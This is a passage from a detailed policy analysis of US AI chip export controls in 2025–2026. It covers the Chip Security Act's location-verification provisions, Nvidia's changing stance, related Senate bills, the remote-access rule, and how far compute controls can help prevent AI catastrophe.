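BIS could also check the location and ownership of exported chips itself, and keep a record of where each one was and who was using it. In return, buyers and sellers could benefit from looser rules, since better security could, according to the bill, allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries. The bill would have Commerce recommend such changes but would not require it to make them.

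### The study that looked like a kill switch

Nvidia and its critics argued all summer about kill switches, which the original bill did not mention. The bill did require the Commerce Department to study, within a year, whether chips needed further security features. The study had to cover ways to prevent tampering, ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and "workload verification", which means checking what kind of computation a chip is doing.

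Disabling a smuggled chip would be one way to modify its functionality. If Commerce found any of these features appropriate, it would have to require them on exported chips within two years of finishing the study. Commerce could therefore have required a kill switch without asking Congress again, though the bill did not order it to, so Nvidia had some reason to worry about this version.

The study also had to estimate each feature's cost, its effect on performance, any new weaknesses it would create, and what it would cost an attacker to defeat it on a large scale. The last estimate is especially useful because any safeguard can be defeated, but a smuggler cares whether doing so costs $100 or $10,000 per chip.

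### How the bill changed

In July 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives circulated a draft that addressed several complaints. It doubled the deadline to a year, let Commerce exempt chips not marketed for AI data centres, and dropped both workload verification and the study of ways to modify smuggled chips. It also added a sentence, which supporters now quote, stating that nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a kill switch.

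The White House endorsed the general idea the same month in its AI Action Plan, which called on the government to explore using "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern, according to Transformer. At the time, the White House was also preparing to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China. The two policies are compatible, since a government can allow sales of weaker chips and still want to know where the stronger ones are.

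Huizenga then tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the defence bill. At the end of August, the draft in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) was still unfinished and contained a bracketed question about which record the companies would have to help BIS maintain. The Chip Security Act did not become law that year.

The Super Micro indictment gave the Chip Security Act new urgency. On March 26, 2026, a week after the indictment, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Committee chairman Brian Mast, a Republican, said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the country needed confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military".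 Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and industry's comments.

At the end of June, Huizenga proposed a much longer version as an amendment to the next defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) differs from the earlier texts like this:

| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
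| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year, after a report to Congress at 210 days and a proposed rule at 270 |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify location | Verify location | Show whether a chip has illegally gone to a "destination of concern" |
| Accepted methods | Left to Commerce | Include audits, company certifications and timing | Similar, and may vary by region and company |
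| Reporting diversion | Compulsory for licence holders | Compulsory for licence holders | Commerce may require it |
| Extra security features | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Compulsory if Commerce identifies them | Optional for Commerce |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | Bill does not direct Commerce to require them | Bill does not direct Commerce to require them |
| New hardware | Commerce could require it | Bill does not direct Commerce to require hardware-based checks | Bill does not direct Commerce to require physical changes |
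| Waiver | None | Possible, with 7 days' notice to Congress | Possible, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

The June text's new wording about destinations suits timing checks better, because it could be enough to show that a chip is not in China. The new wording about hardware is also clearer. The July draft could be read as protecting companies from any check that used the secret keys already in their chips, while the June text protects them only from having to change the chip.

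But the amendment also lets Commerce do very little. The requirement applies only as far as it is "consistent with the recommendations" in Commerce's own report, so an administration that wanted to please Nvidia could recommend only a few audits. The reporting duty, which would have made companies act on what they learned, became optional. In November 2026 the bill had not passed, and its supporters hoped to add it to the Senate's defence bill.

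### Whether the checks are feasible

In July 2025, seven trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to oppose the bill. They said nobody had tested location checks at global scale or against people trying to cheat, and that demonstrations in controlled conditions showed little about how the checks would work on tens of millions of chips. Transformer reports that they wanted a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" first. The associations proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that evaluates security technology, lead the review.

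The Semiconductor Industry Association took the same position in early March 2026, when its president, John Neuffer, said it could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (*SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*, 2026).

Some of this was fair, since the H100 prototype was only a small demonstration. The associations also pointed out that some data centres are not connected to the internet.

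The bill allows for these problems, however. It requires only feasible techniques, and from July 2025 the drafts accepted audits and certifications in place of timing, so an operator with an isolated data centre could let an auditor in. Neuffer's complaint about "on-chip mechanisms" fits the bill as Huizenga introduced it better than it fits those drafts. The June 2026 amendment also added a study, with public consultation, before the rule. This is close to the review that the associations had asked for, except that they wanted Congress to wait for the results before deciding whether to require anything.

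Critics of the original 180-day deadline said that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Transformer that the design does not need to change, because Nvidia's own documents show the necessary key is already in its processors. This makes a year look much more realistic than the critics suggested, though it is still unclear how long the rest of the system would take to build and test.

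Nvidia has said different things about whether it can track its products. In 2024, when some of its small Jetson computers turned up second-hand, the company said that it "cannot track products after they are sold", according to HotHardware's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips*. By December 2025 it had software that could roughly locate its data-centre chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had previously shown this feature only in private.

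Foster says Nvidia went further in private. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that whenever technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". These representatives were working with him on the technical questions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster did not ask why Nvidia was not already doing it voluntarily.

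This account relies on one bill sponsor's memory of private conversations. He said Nvidia "never put anything in writing", and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it. But his account is believable, because Nvidia had by then released a product that does something similar.

Foster's account undermines the suggestion that Nvidia itself would find the requirement impossible to meet, but it does not quite contradict the trade association. "We can do this" may mean that Nvidia can make its chips respond to a location check, while the association doubts that the check would stop smugglers. The association also speaks for companies whose chips may be harder to adapt.

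### Cost, false alarms and other ways to stop smuggling

Neuffer also called the security features "complex, costly, and unproven". Known estimates put the cost of running the technology at $12.5 million a year or less. According to Bot Mutiny, a September 2026 publication from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that timing checks would be the most cost-effective of the bill's options.

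Following up suspicious readings could cost more. If a system checked 10 million chips and one in a thousand failed for an innocent reason, such as a broken connection, someone would have to investigate 10,000 cases. The June 2026 amendment would reduce this burden by giving companies reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before reporting a failure. Checking whole data centres together would reduce it further, since a fault in one building's network could otherwise produce thousands of identical reports.

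The trade associations suggested spending money on the agencies that enforce the controls before placing new requirements on companies. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not be enough for the bureau to do its job.

In the alleged Super Micro scheme, inspectors looked at dummy servers, so having more inspectors would not necessarily have caught it. A timing check might have exposed it sooner, because a dummy server has no working chip to respond.

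CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the government certify chip distributors, require the use of approved shipping companies that report to BIS, and replace paper shipping documents with digital ones. CSIS thinks evasion is probably more common than officials suspect, because they underestimate how smugglers combine different methods. Its plan would cover chips in transit, which timing checks miss, but would do less about a customer who receives chips legitimately and sells them a year later. Regular location checks help most in that case.

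The associations also pointed out that Chinese companies can use American chips over the internet or send employees abroad to train models. The bill doesn't address either practice, but that isn't a reason to ignore smuggling. If BIS blocked remote access but not smuggling, buyers would have more reason to smuggle.

### Security holes and kill switches

In August 2025 Nvidia published a blog post under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It argued that any backdoor (a hidden way into a system) built into its chips would eventually help hackers and hostile governments. The trade associations had warned that rushing to add security features could create new weaknesses.

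The argument against letting outsiders control a chip is sound, and most security experts would agree with it, but answering a location check does not give anyone that control. The CAIS Action Fund replied that it did not want backdoors either and supported the bill for that reason. In its post, Nvidia accepted features like a phone's "find my phone" function because they are optional software that the user controls. A timing check that ran as ordinary software would be similar in most respects, except that the bill might not let the owner turn it off.

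Nvidia's own location software weakens the security objection. The finance site Parameter reports that the software turns network data into geographic coordinates and gives outsiders no way to intervene. Its headline linked the software to the $160 million smuggling case. If Nvidia can offer this safely to customers who want it, a compulsory version need not be much more dangerous. However, a compulsory version would be a more attractive target because an attacker who found a flaw could exploit it on every exported chip.

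The bill's protection against such flaws became slightly weaker. The July 2025 draft said that nothing in it directed Commerce to require a mechanism that would "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. The June 2026 amendment changed this to "meaningfully undermine". The change is reasonable, since almost any added software creates some risk, but it leaves Commerce to decide how much risk is acceptable.

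Nvidia has a stronger case when it worries about what might follow location checks. A few weeks before he and Huizenga introduced the bill, Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up at all. The bill did not include this, but in the November 2026 interview Foster said he would propose it the following year, in a bill requiring a valid licence before an advanced GPU could connect. That requirement would effectively be a kill switch. A company that accepted location checks in 2026 could therefore be fighting a remote shutdown proposal in 2027, with the technical groundwork already in place.

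This is a reason to oppose Foster's next bill, and perhaps to ask that this one forbid Commerce from requiring kill switches, which its present wording does not do. It is a weaker reason to oppose location checks, because Congress could order a kill switch whether or not the checks existed.

### Whether foreign buyers would go elsewhere

Neuffer also warned that the bill would undermine "global trust in American semiconductor technologies". A foreign government might not want the US Commerce Department to keep a record of its chips, even if the record contained only a location and a user's name. If enough buyers felt that way, they would turn to Huawei, and the United States would lose the sales and be unable to check those buyers' chips.

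China's reaction is the main evidence for this. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 two months after the bill appeared, and according to Transformer, the bill contributed to Chinese concerns. But the bill probably would not have applied to the H20. Beijing also had other reasons to discourage purchases of American chips, as its later refusals of the H200 showed, and a measure against smuggling chips into China was unlikely to reassure the Chinese government.

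Buyers in Malaysia, India or the Gulf matter more, and there is little evidence about what they would do. Most of them could not easily switch to Huawei in 2025 or 2026, but that will change if Huawei catches up. The June 2026 amendment provides for this by letting Commerce waive the requirement, but the conditions are strict. Commerce would have to find that the checks placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips.

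The checks might help some buyers. An honest data-centre company in Malaysia suffers when Washington treats all Malaysian buyers as possible smugglers, and it could get licences sooner if it had a reliable way to prove where its chips are. The July 2025 draft would have encouraged Commerce to offer faster licensing for chips with better security, but the June 2026 amendment only calls for recommendations on more flexible export rules. A firm promise of easier access would give foreign buyers a much better reason to accept the checks.

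## The Senate defence bill and Nvidia's change of position, July to December 2026

In July 2026 senators added three export-control measures to their version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would limit which chips American companies can sell to China, the Chip Security Act would require location verification, and the MATCH Act would restrict exports of chipmaking machines. In September Nvidia and AMD were still lobbying the White House against such provisions. By December Nvidia was saying it trusted Congress to limit its sales, and it had made location checks compulsory for some customers.

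### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Banks wrote the AI OVERWATCH Act as a successor to his GAIN AI Act. It would bar American companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern for 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes these as Blackwell-class chips, one generation ahead of Nvidia's H200.

BIS already presumes that it will refuse licences for Blackwell sales to China, so the ban would change little at first. It would mainly limit the president's power to relax the policy. The H200 also faced a presumption of denial until December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it. If the act became law, he could not do the same for Blackwell until the 18 months were over, unless Congress agreed.

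In a press release published in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Banks presents the act as a way to write Trump's own policy into law. He describes the limits fairly but leaves out the president's loss of discretion.

Sales of weaker chips such as the H200 could continue. Before approving them, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply, break existing rules on buyers and uses, or help unauthorised companies get remote access. It would also have to license each sale individually.

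The GAIN AI Act would have required Nvidia itself to certify that American customers came first. The new act gives that job to Commerce, which is much easier for chipmakers to accept because a department that wants to approve a sale will probably find a way to certify it. Banks's summary of the new act also no longer mentions a right of first refusal for American buyers.

Faisal reports that the act would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. This power would be difficult to use because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision without passing a law, which the president can veto. Opponents of a sale would therefore usually need a two-thirds vote in both chambers, though the 30 days would give them time to object in public.

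### The MATCH Act and chipmaking machines

The MATCH Act is Ricketts's bill, and its other sponsors include Schumer. It would work like this:

1. The Commerce and State Departments ask allied governments to stop their companies from supplying restricted chipmaking machines to chip factories in China and other adversary countries.
2. The allies have 150 days to bring their export controls into line.
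3. If an ally does not, the United States applies its own controls to that country's companies.

The act would mainly affect ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Roll Call reports that the Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which supplies deep ultraviolet lithography machines. These are older than ASML's most advanced machines, but manufacturers still use them to make AI chips.

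Chinese factories can keep the machines they already have, so the rules on servicing may matter as much as those on new sales. Negotiators softened the servicing rules. The act would make ASML ask for American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than ban it from doing so, according to Faisal.

This measure bears directly on Nvidia's argument that banning chip sales to China hands Huawei a protected market. If Huawei and its suppliers cannot get enough machines, they cannot make enough chips to fill that market. China would then be short of both American and Chinese chips, which is why Amodei supported the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts together. But the plan needs allies to cooperate, or at least tolerate American pressure. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue to come from China this year, so it has more to lose in the short run than Nvidia, which expects no Chinese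 revenue.

### How the House and Senate versions differ

All three measures reached the defence bill through the Senate. Wicker agreed to put the Chip Security Act in the manager's amendment, a package of changes offered by the senator in charge of a bill. But the Senate did not take up the bill before the November elections. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

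The two chambers' texts also differed on location verification. Cotton's Senate version would require exporters to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with. Huizenga's June draft for the House defence bill would let the Commerce Department decide whether to require such reports.

In December, leaders of both chambers were considering a version that would direct Commerce to require what Faisal called "location tracking or inventory monitoring". Inventory monitoring could mean anything from frequent electronic checks to an occasional count of the machines, so the effect would depend largely on how Commerce wrote the rule.

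### The campaign against the measures

China objected first. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported its complaint within days of the Senate's decision. American companies followed on September 3 with a letter to congressional leaders, signed by groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google.

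In the letter, the groups asked Congress to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. They argued that it would do harm even to make Washington look as if it was gaining more control over American technology. Neuffer had already raised this worry about foreign trust. Engineers can test whether location checks work, but they could not answer this objection by changing the technology, because it is about how foreign customers would feel.

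Nvidia and AMD also asked the White House to strip the provisions on selling chips to China from the defence bill, or at least soften them, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). The request covered the AI OVERWATCH Act. A similar approach had worked in 2025, when the White House helped get the GAIN AI Act removed. Roll Call, citing Axios, notes that Anthropic did not join the industry's campaign.

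Senate Democrats used Xi's visit to Washington in late September to press for votes on the bills. Warren said that Huang "should be nowhere near the negotiating table" during the visit. At that point Nvidia had shown little sign of changing its position.

### Megaspeed and Huang's resignation

In November, reports linked Huang personally to a customer under suspicion. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had reportedly agreed to buy $12 billion of AI chips from Nvidia, some of which may have gone to China. Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, reportedly helped arrange the deals. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that US policymakers are looking into whether she was working for the Chinese government.

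Jensen Huang had an undisclosed relationship with her. The relationship matters for export enforcement because Nvidia is supposed to check whether its customers might divert chips, and its chief executive had a personal reason to trust this one. It does not show that he knew of any diversion, and he denies believing there was any.

At $40,000 a chip, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips, about twice the CNAS median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China in 2024. If Megaspeed had sent on even a tenth of them, 30,000 chips would have come from one customer, and Nvidia could hardly have kept calling the amount smuggled negligible.

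Huang resigned shortly before mid-November, and Nvidia reinstated him less than two weeks later, on November 23. NPR reported that the board, citing input from the US government, said his return posed no risk to national security.

### The rule on remote access

While Huang was away, the government published its rule on renting American chips to Chinese companies. It came only days after the resignation, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal. But the rule is 132 pages long, so officials must have started writing it well before then. The scandal may have affected its timing more than its requirements.

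The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Kessler, the head of BIS, had been pressing his staff to approve H200 sales faster, so the White House may have wanted somebody else to draft a tougher policy. BIS may also have wanted companies to know whom to blame for the rule.

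The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the sender knows that the data centre will provide a lot of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or another embargoed country. It calls AI "super intelligence", a term the administration adopted by executive order, but covers the same chips as before.

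Morrison Foerster explains that the requirement applies above a combined TPP of 12,000,000. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 760

This limit is low. Even at full speed, 760 H100s would take more than four years to perform the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that the diffusion rule had used to identify frontier models. The limit therefore also affects Chinese companies that want to train smaller models or run finished ones for customers.

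An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting work between networked sites. Suppose a company rents 500 H100s in Malaysia and 300 in Thailand to Chinese customers. Each site is under the limit, but if they share work over a network, they count as one, and their combined TPP of about 12.7 million exceeds the limit. The operator would also need a licence if it bought the chips for local customers and later rented them to Chinese ones.

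BIS will consider applications for these licences case by case, but it starts from a presumption of refusal if a Chinese company wants to own Blackwell chips. The new rule is therefore more lenient towards renting than buying, although a company can train the same model either way.

Chinese companies can still rent chips to run "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a user sees. This exemption could be hard to enforce, because a company like ByteDance both recommends videos and trains AI models, and the same chips can do both. A location check cannot show what a chip is being used for. Workload verification might have shown this, but negotiators dropped it from the Chip Security Act in 2025. BIS will have to rely on what data centres know about their customers, and it has told data centres to check who owns those customers, directly or indirectly.

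The rule's separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil does not apply to American-owned companies there, as long as the exporter reports the sales. So Microsoft could receive chips in Malaysia without the country licence, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply for one. Commerce also threatened to impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion and to lower their status in the export-control system.

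Data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or face future restrictions. The public can comment until January 19. The same rule repealed the AI diffusion rule, including its control on exporting model weights, a year and a half after BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule.

The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. Congress gave BIS power over exports, but a chip does not move when somebody rents it over the internet. The rule therefore requires a licence to deliver the chip to the data centre, and also requires one if the customers later change. An operator could argue in court that a chip in the same rack, with the same owner, has not moved. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about earlier rentals contestable too. A law that clearly covered remote access would settle much of this, and the AI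 OVERWATCH Act now includes language on it from Republican senator Dave McCormick.

### Nvidia's programme of November 30

On November 30, three days before Huang was due to testify to the Senate, Nvidia announced a larger compliance programme. Its main new commitment concerned neoclouds, companies whose business is renting out AI chips. Neoclouds based outside the United States will have to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, so that they can prove to BIS auditors where their chips are.

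Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small share of what it sells. Its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October. If only half of that came from chips at $40,000 each, it sold about 1.3 million chips, and 100,000 is less than 8 per cent of that.

Nvidia promised to apply the remote-access rule worldwide and supported a law to authorise it. It also wrote that it had "confidence in Congress" to decide with the administration which chips, and how many, could go to countries of concern. Bloomberg described the programme as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*).

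The company will also have a new chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board. The board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. Reporting to the board is a sensible precaution after Megaspeed, because an officer who answered only to Huang would have found it hard to question one of his contacts.

The programme does not reach every buyer that could divert chips, because smugglers often use shell companies that need not be neoclouds and may never switch the servers on. The requirement should work better against established cloud companies, which need Nvidia's support and want to buy its next generation of chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expects the changes to especially affect Nvidia's business partners in Malaysia and Singapore.

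### The hearing of December 3

Huang was the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on December 3. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and that he would demand that Nvidia keep all its records on these matters. Warren asked how Huang had put profit ahead of security "and why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The day before the hearing, Lee published a timeline of the warnings the Trump administration received and how it responded (Lee, 2026, *Nvidia Chips to China*).

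Huang acknowledged at the hearing that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In his written statement, he said he had come to see that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together. He said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia would keep investigating and cooperate with any government inquiry. He also denied giving Alice Huang confidential information or believing that she was a Chinese agent.

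His main defence was that, to his knowledge, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was passing them on to China or planned to. This carefully worded claim concerns only what Nvidia believed, so it could be true even if some of its chips reached China. A seller is generally liable only for diversion that it knew about.

Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose his bill, the GAIN AI Act, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment.

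### What Nvidia now accepts

Nvidia has moved a long way on some questions and hardly at all on others:

| Question | Earlier position | Position by December 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone smuggle its chips to China? | No evidence of it (May 2025), then a "drop in the bucket" (October 2026) | Yes, and Nvidia cannot stop it alone |
| Who should use its location check? | Customers who want to (December 2025) | All neoclouds based outside the United States |
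| Should there be limits on renting chips? | Opposed the diffusion rule, which limited some rentals (January 2025) | Follows the new rule and supports a law to authorise it |
| Who should limit sales to China? | Asked the White House to remove or soften Congress's limits (September 2026) | Congress, working with the administration |
| Should American customers come first? | They already do, so no law is needed (autumn 2025) | Says it has always supported this |

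Nvidia's clearest reversal is its admission that smuggling is a real problem. Its position on Congress has changed less than it appears. Nvidia complained, among other things, that officials had written the diffusion rule "without proper legislative review", as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden's new AI restrictions as 'misguided'* reported, so the company can say that it always wanted Congress involved. But it tried to stop the limits Congress proposed in the GAIN AI Act and again in the AI OVERWATCH Act.

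Nvidia has also not said what the limits should be. It wants Congress to set "appropriate" ones and to "adapt those limits as technology advances". That wording would be consistent with asking for Blackwell to be legal in China as soon as a newer generation comes out, which a fixed 18-month ban would not allow.

Huang's written statement named none of the three bills. Banks seems to have understood him as supporting the AI OVERWATCH Act, but Huang could trust Congress to set limits without backing the limits in that act. The statement also did not endorse a legal duty to verify chip locations or report diversion, and it did not mention chipmaking machines. It did not soften Nvidia's refusal to build kill switches either. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports that the company said its chips "do not and should not" have them.

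Some of the concessions required little of Nvidia. It had already stopped selling the H200 in China and expected no revenue there, so it gave up little by letting Congress decide on those sales. It had also already developed Fleet Intelligence. Supporting a law on remote access could cost it more, since Jefferies expects the rule to reduce its revenue by tens of billions of dollars. But the rule was already in force, and a clear law would at least apply equally to AMD. A hostile hearing was three days away, so it made sense for Nvidia to offer these concessions even if its views had not changed.

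### A company's tool and a legal duty

If a cloud company in Malaysia refused to install Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia could stop selling to it, but would have to weigh the loss of a customer each time a company refused. Nvidia also decides which customers must use the software, and could exempt some or end the programme next year. The programme does not affect AMD's customers.

Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would decide which chips to check, and the requirement would cover AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. Exporting chips without meeting it would be illegal. The Act ought to appeal to Nvidia, which now imposes checks anyway, because the company would no longer risk losing sales to competitors that don't. Nvidia's programme also undermines the trade associations' argument about foreign trust, because Nvidia now requires foreign customers to be able to prove to the US government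 where their chips are.

The legal duty could still prove weaker in practice than Nvidia's software. If Commerce accepted an occasional inventory as enough, the software would probably detect more missing chips than the inventory would. An official requirement to use timing checks, with independent access to the results, would be stronger than either.

### Where the bill stands

Shortly before the hearing began, Scott agreed to add all three measures to the final defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that this was the first time he had signalled support for them. His agreement mattered because the Banking Committee oversees export controls in the Senate. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed.

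The measures were therefore in a much better position than the GAIN AI Act had been a year earlier, when negotiators left it out. But they were not yet law on December 5, 2026. Bloomberg had reported that leaders might release the text of the defence bill within days, and both chambers would then have to pass it.

The White House has been less clear about the measures than it was about the GAIN AI Act. When Democrats pressed for votes on them in September, its spokesman, Kush Desai, said the administration had "implemented the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". In the remarks Roll Call quoted, he did not say whether Trump would sign the bills. The administration has since imposed its own restrictions on remote access, and Banks has made the AI OVERWATCH Act easier for Trump to accept by calling it Trump's own policy. Trump could still veto the whole defence bill, as he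 did in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, but Congress overrode that veto.

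## What the dispute means for preventing AI catastrophes by controlling computing power

Most people arguing about the H200 and the Chip Security Act care about trade, China or both. Some of them also hope that control over chips will help governments prevent an AI catastrophe, and they have at least four different uses in mind:

- A country could slow down its rivals and spend its lead on making its own models safer.
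- Governments could find out who has enough chips to train a dangerous model.
- They could keep chips away from developers who would be reckless with them.
- Countries that agreed to limit or pause training could check that the others were complying.

Export controls and location checks help with all of these to some extent. What they leave out is easiest to see in an example.

### A training run on 10,000 H100s

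Suppose that a data centre in Malaysia has 10,000 H100s and rents all of them to one customer, who wants to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Biden's 2023 reporting order and the diffusion rule both used that number to pick out frontier models. An H100 can do 989.4 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40 per cent of the peak rate is a reasonable assumption for a large run. This share is called utilisation. Avellar and Grunewald give a formula that cloud providers could use to work out a customer's total:

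operations = peak rate of one chip × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Together the 10,000 chips perform about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, so the run takes:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>18</sup>) = 25 million seconds, or about 290 days

Throughout those 290 days, a landmark server in Singapore would get quick, correctly signed replies from all 10,000 chips. It would get the same replies if the chips were running a chatbot or sitting idle. The location check would prove that nobody had smuggled the chips to Shenzhen, but a government would learn very little from it about whether they were being used to develop a dangerous model.

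| Question about the cluster | What could answer it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Timing their replies | Nvidia will require it of foreign neoclouds, but no law does |
| Who owns them? | Export records and ownership checks | Exporters do basic checks |
| Who rents them? | The data centre's customer records | BIS expects data centres to look for Chinese owners |
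| How much computing has each customer done? | Usage logs and bills | Avellar and Grunewald propose audits |
| What did the customer compute? | Taps on the network, re-running part of the work | Researchers still have to build and test the tools |

Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, cloud providers would report each large customer's total to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or an auditor twice a year. That would work for the run in Malaysia, because at least one report would arrive before it finished. But frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 H100s, according to O'Gara and colleagues. A cluster of that size would need only 29 days for the same run and could finish months before the next report.

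A customer could also rent 2,000 chips from each of five companies, so that each company saw only a fifth of the run. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that cloud providers share information, as banks do to catch fraud. The totals would still be rough. An H100 works twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a provider that assumed 16 bits when the customer used 8 would count only half of the operations.

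### Seeing who holds large clusters

Location checks help most with finding out who has a lot of chips. Licence applications and shipping records already tell BIS who bought many of the exported chips, and regular checks would show whether the buyers still had them. Avellar and Grunewald also want exporters to investigate risky customers more thoroughly by tracing a company's ultimate owners instead of accepting the name on the order. They rate this as moderately effective because a company with a complex enough structure can still hide its owners. The investigation also happens only before the sale, so it would not reveal that a customer had changed hands a year later.

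The checks would miss most of the world's chips, though, because the Chip Security Act applies only to exports and most of the chips are in the United States. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* puts the American share of AI supercomputing capacity at 75 per cent and China's at 15. Even if the checks worked on every chip outside those two countries, they would cover about a tenth of the world's capacity, plus any chips American companies had legally sold to China with the mechanism installed. The developers most likely to train the first really dangerous model mostly have their clusters in the United States.

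The US government can require companies on its territory to report their computing power and the AI models they train, without any new technology. It did so under an order from President Biden, but Trump repealed that order, and the Chip Security Act does not replace it.

### Keeping chips from reckless developers

Export controls can keep chips from particular buyers, but mostly select those buyers by nationality. A Chinese laboratory that tests its models carefully cannot freely buy H100s, while a careless startup in France can. The Entity List depends more on a buyer's conduct, but BIS uses it for military links and human rights abuses, not for skipping safety tests. Some evidence, including their models' weaker refusals of malicious requests, suggests that Chinese developers are less careful on average, so nationality is of some use as a guide, but it is a poor substitute for looking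 at what a developer does.

O'Gara and colleagues describe controls that would depend less on who the buyer is. Chips could encrypt the links between them so that only a limited number can work together. If the limit were 1,000 H100s, the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run would take about eight years, unless the developer found a way to train across many separate groups. A university could still use its chips normally. This would require a hardware change, and the 2026 draft of the Chip Security Act says it does not direct Commerce to require one.

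Denying chips also does little to stop people who need only a few. Avellar and Grunewald admit that some of the worst uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not take much computing power, and that a determined group could get enough at home or from smugglers. A reckless group can also skip the 290-day training run by downloading a finished model. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer no longer controls such a model.

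Better training methods gradually weaken the controls too. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, the number of H100s needed to match this year's model in 290 days would fall like this:

| Years later | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 625 |
| 3 | 156 |

After two years, a Chinese company could train the model on rented chips without reaching the November 2026 rule's limit of about 760 H100s. Amodei's figure is only a guess, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. If costs halved each year, the company would have to wait four years instead of two.

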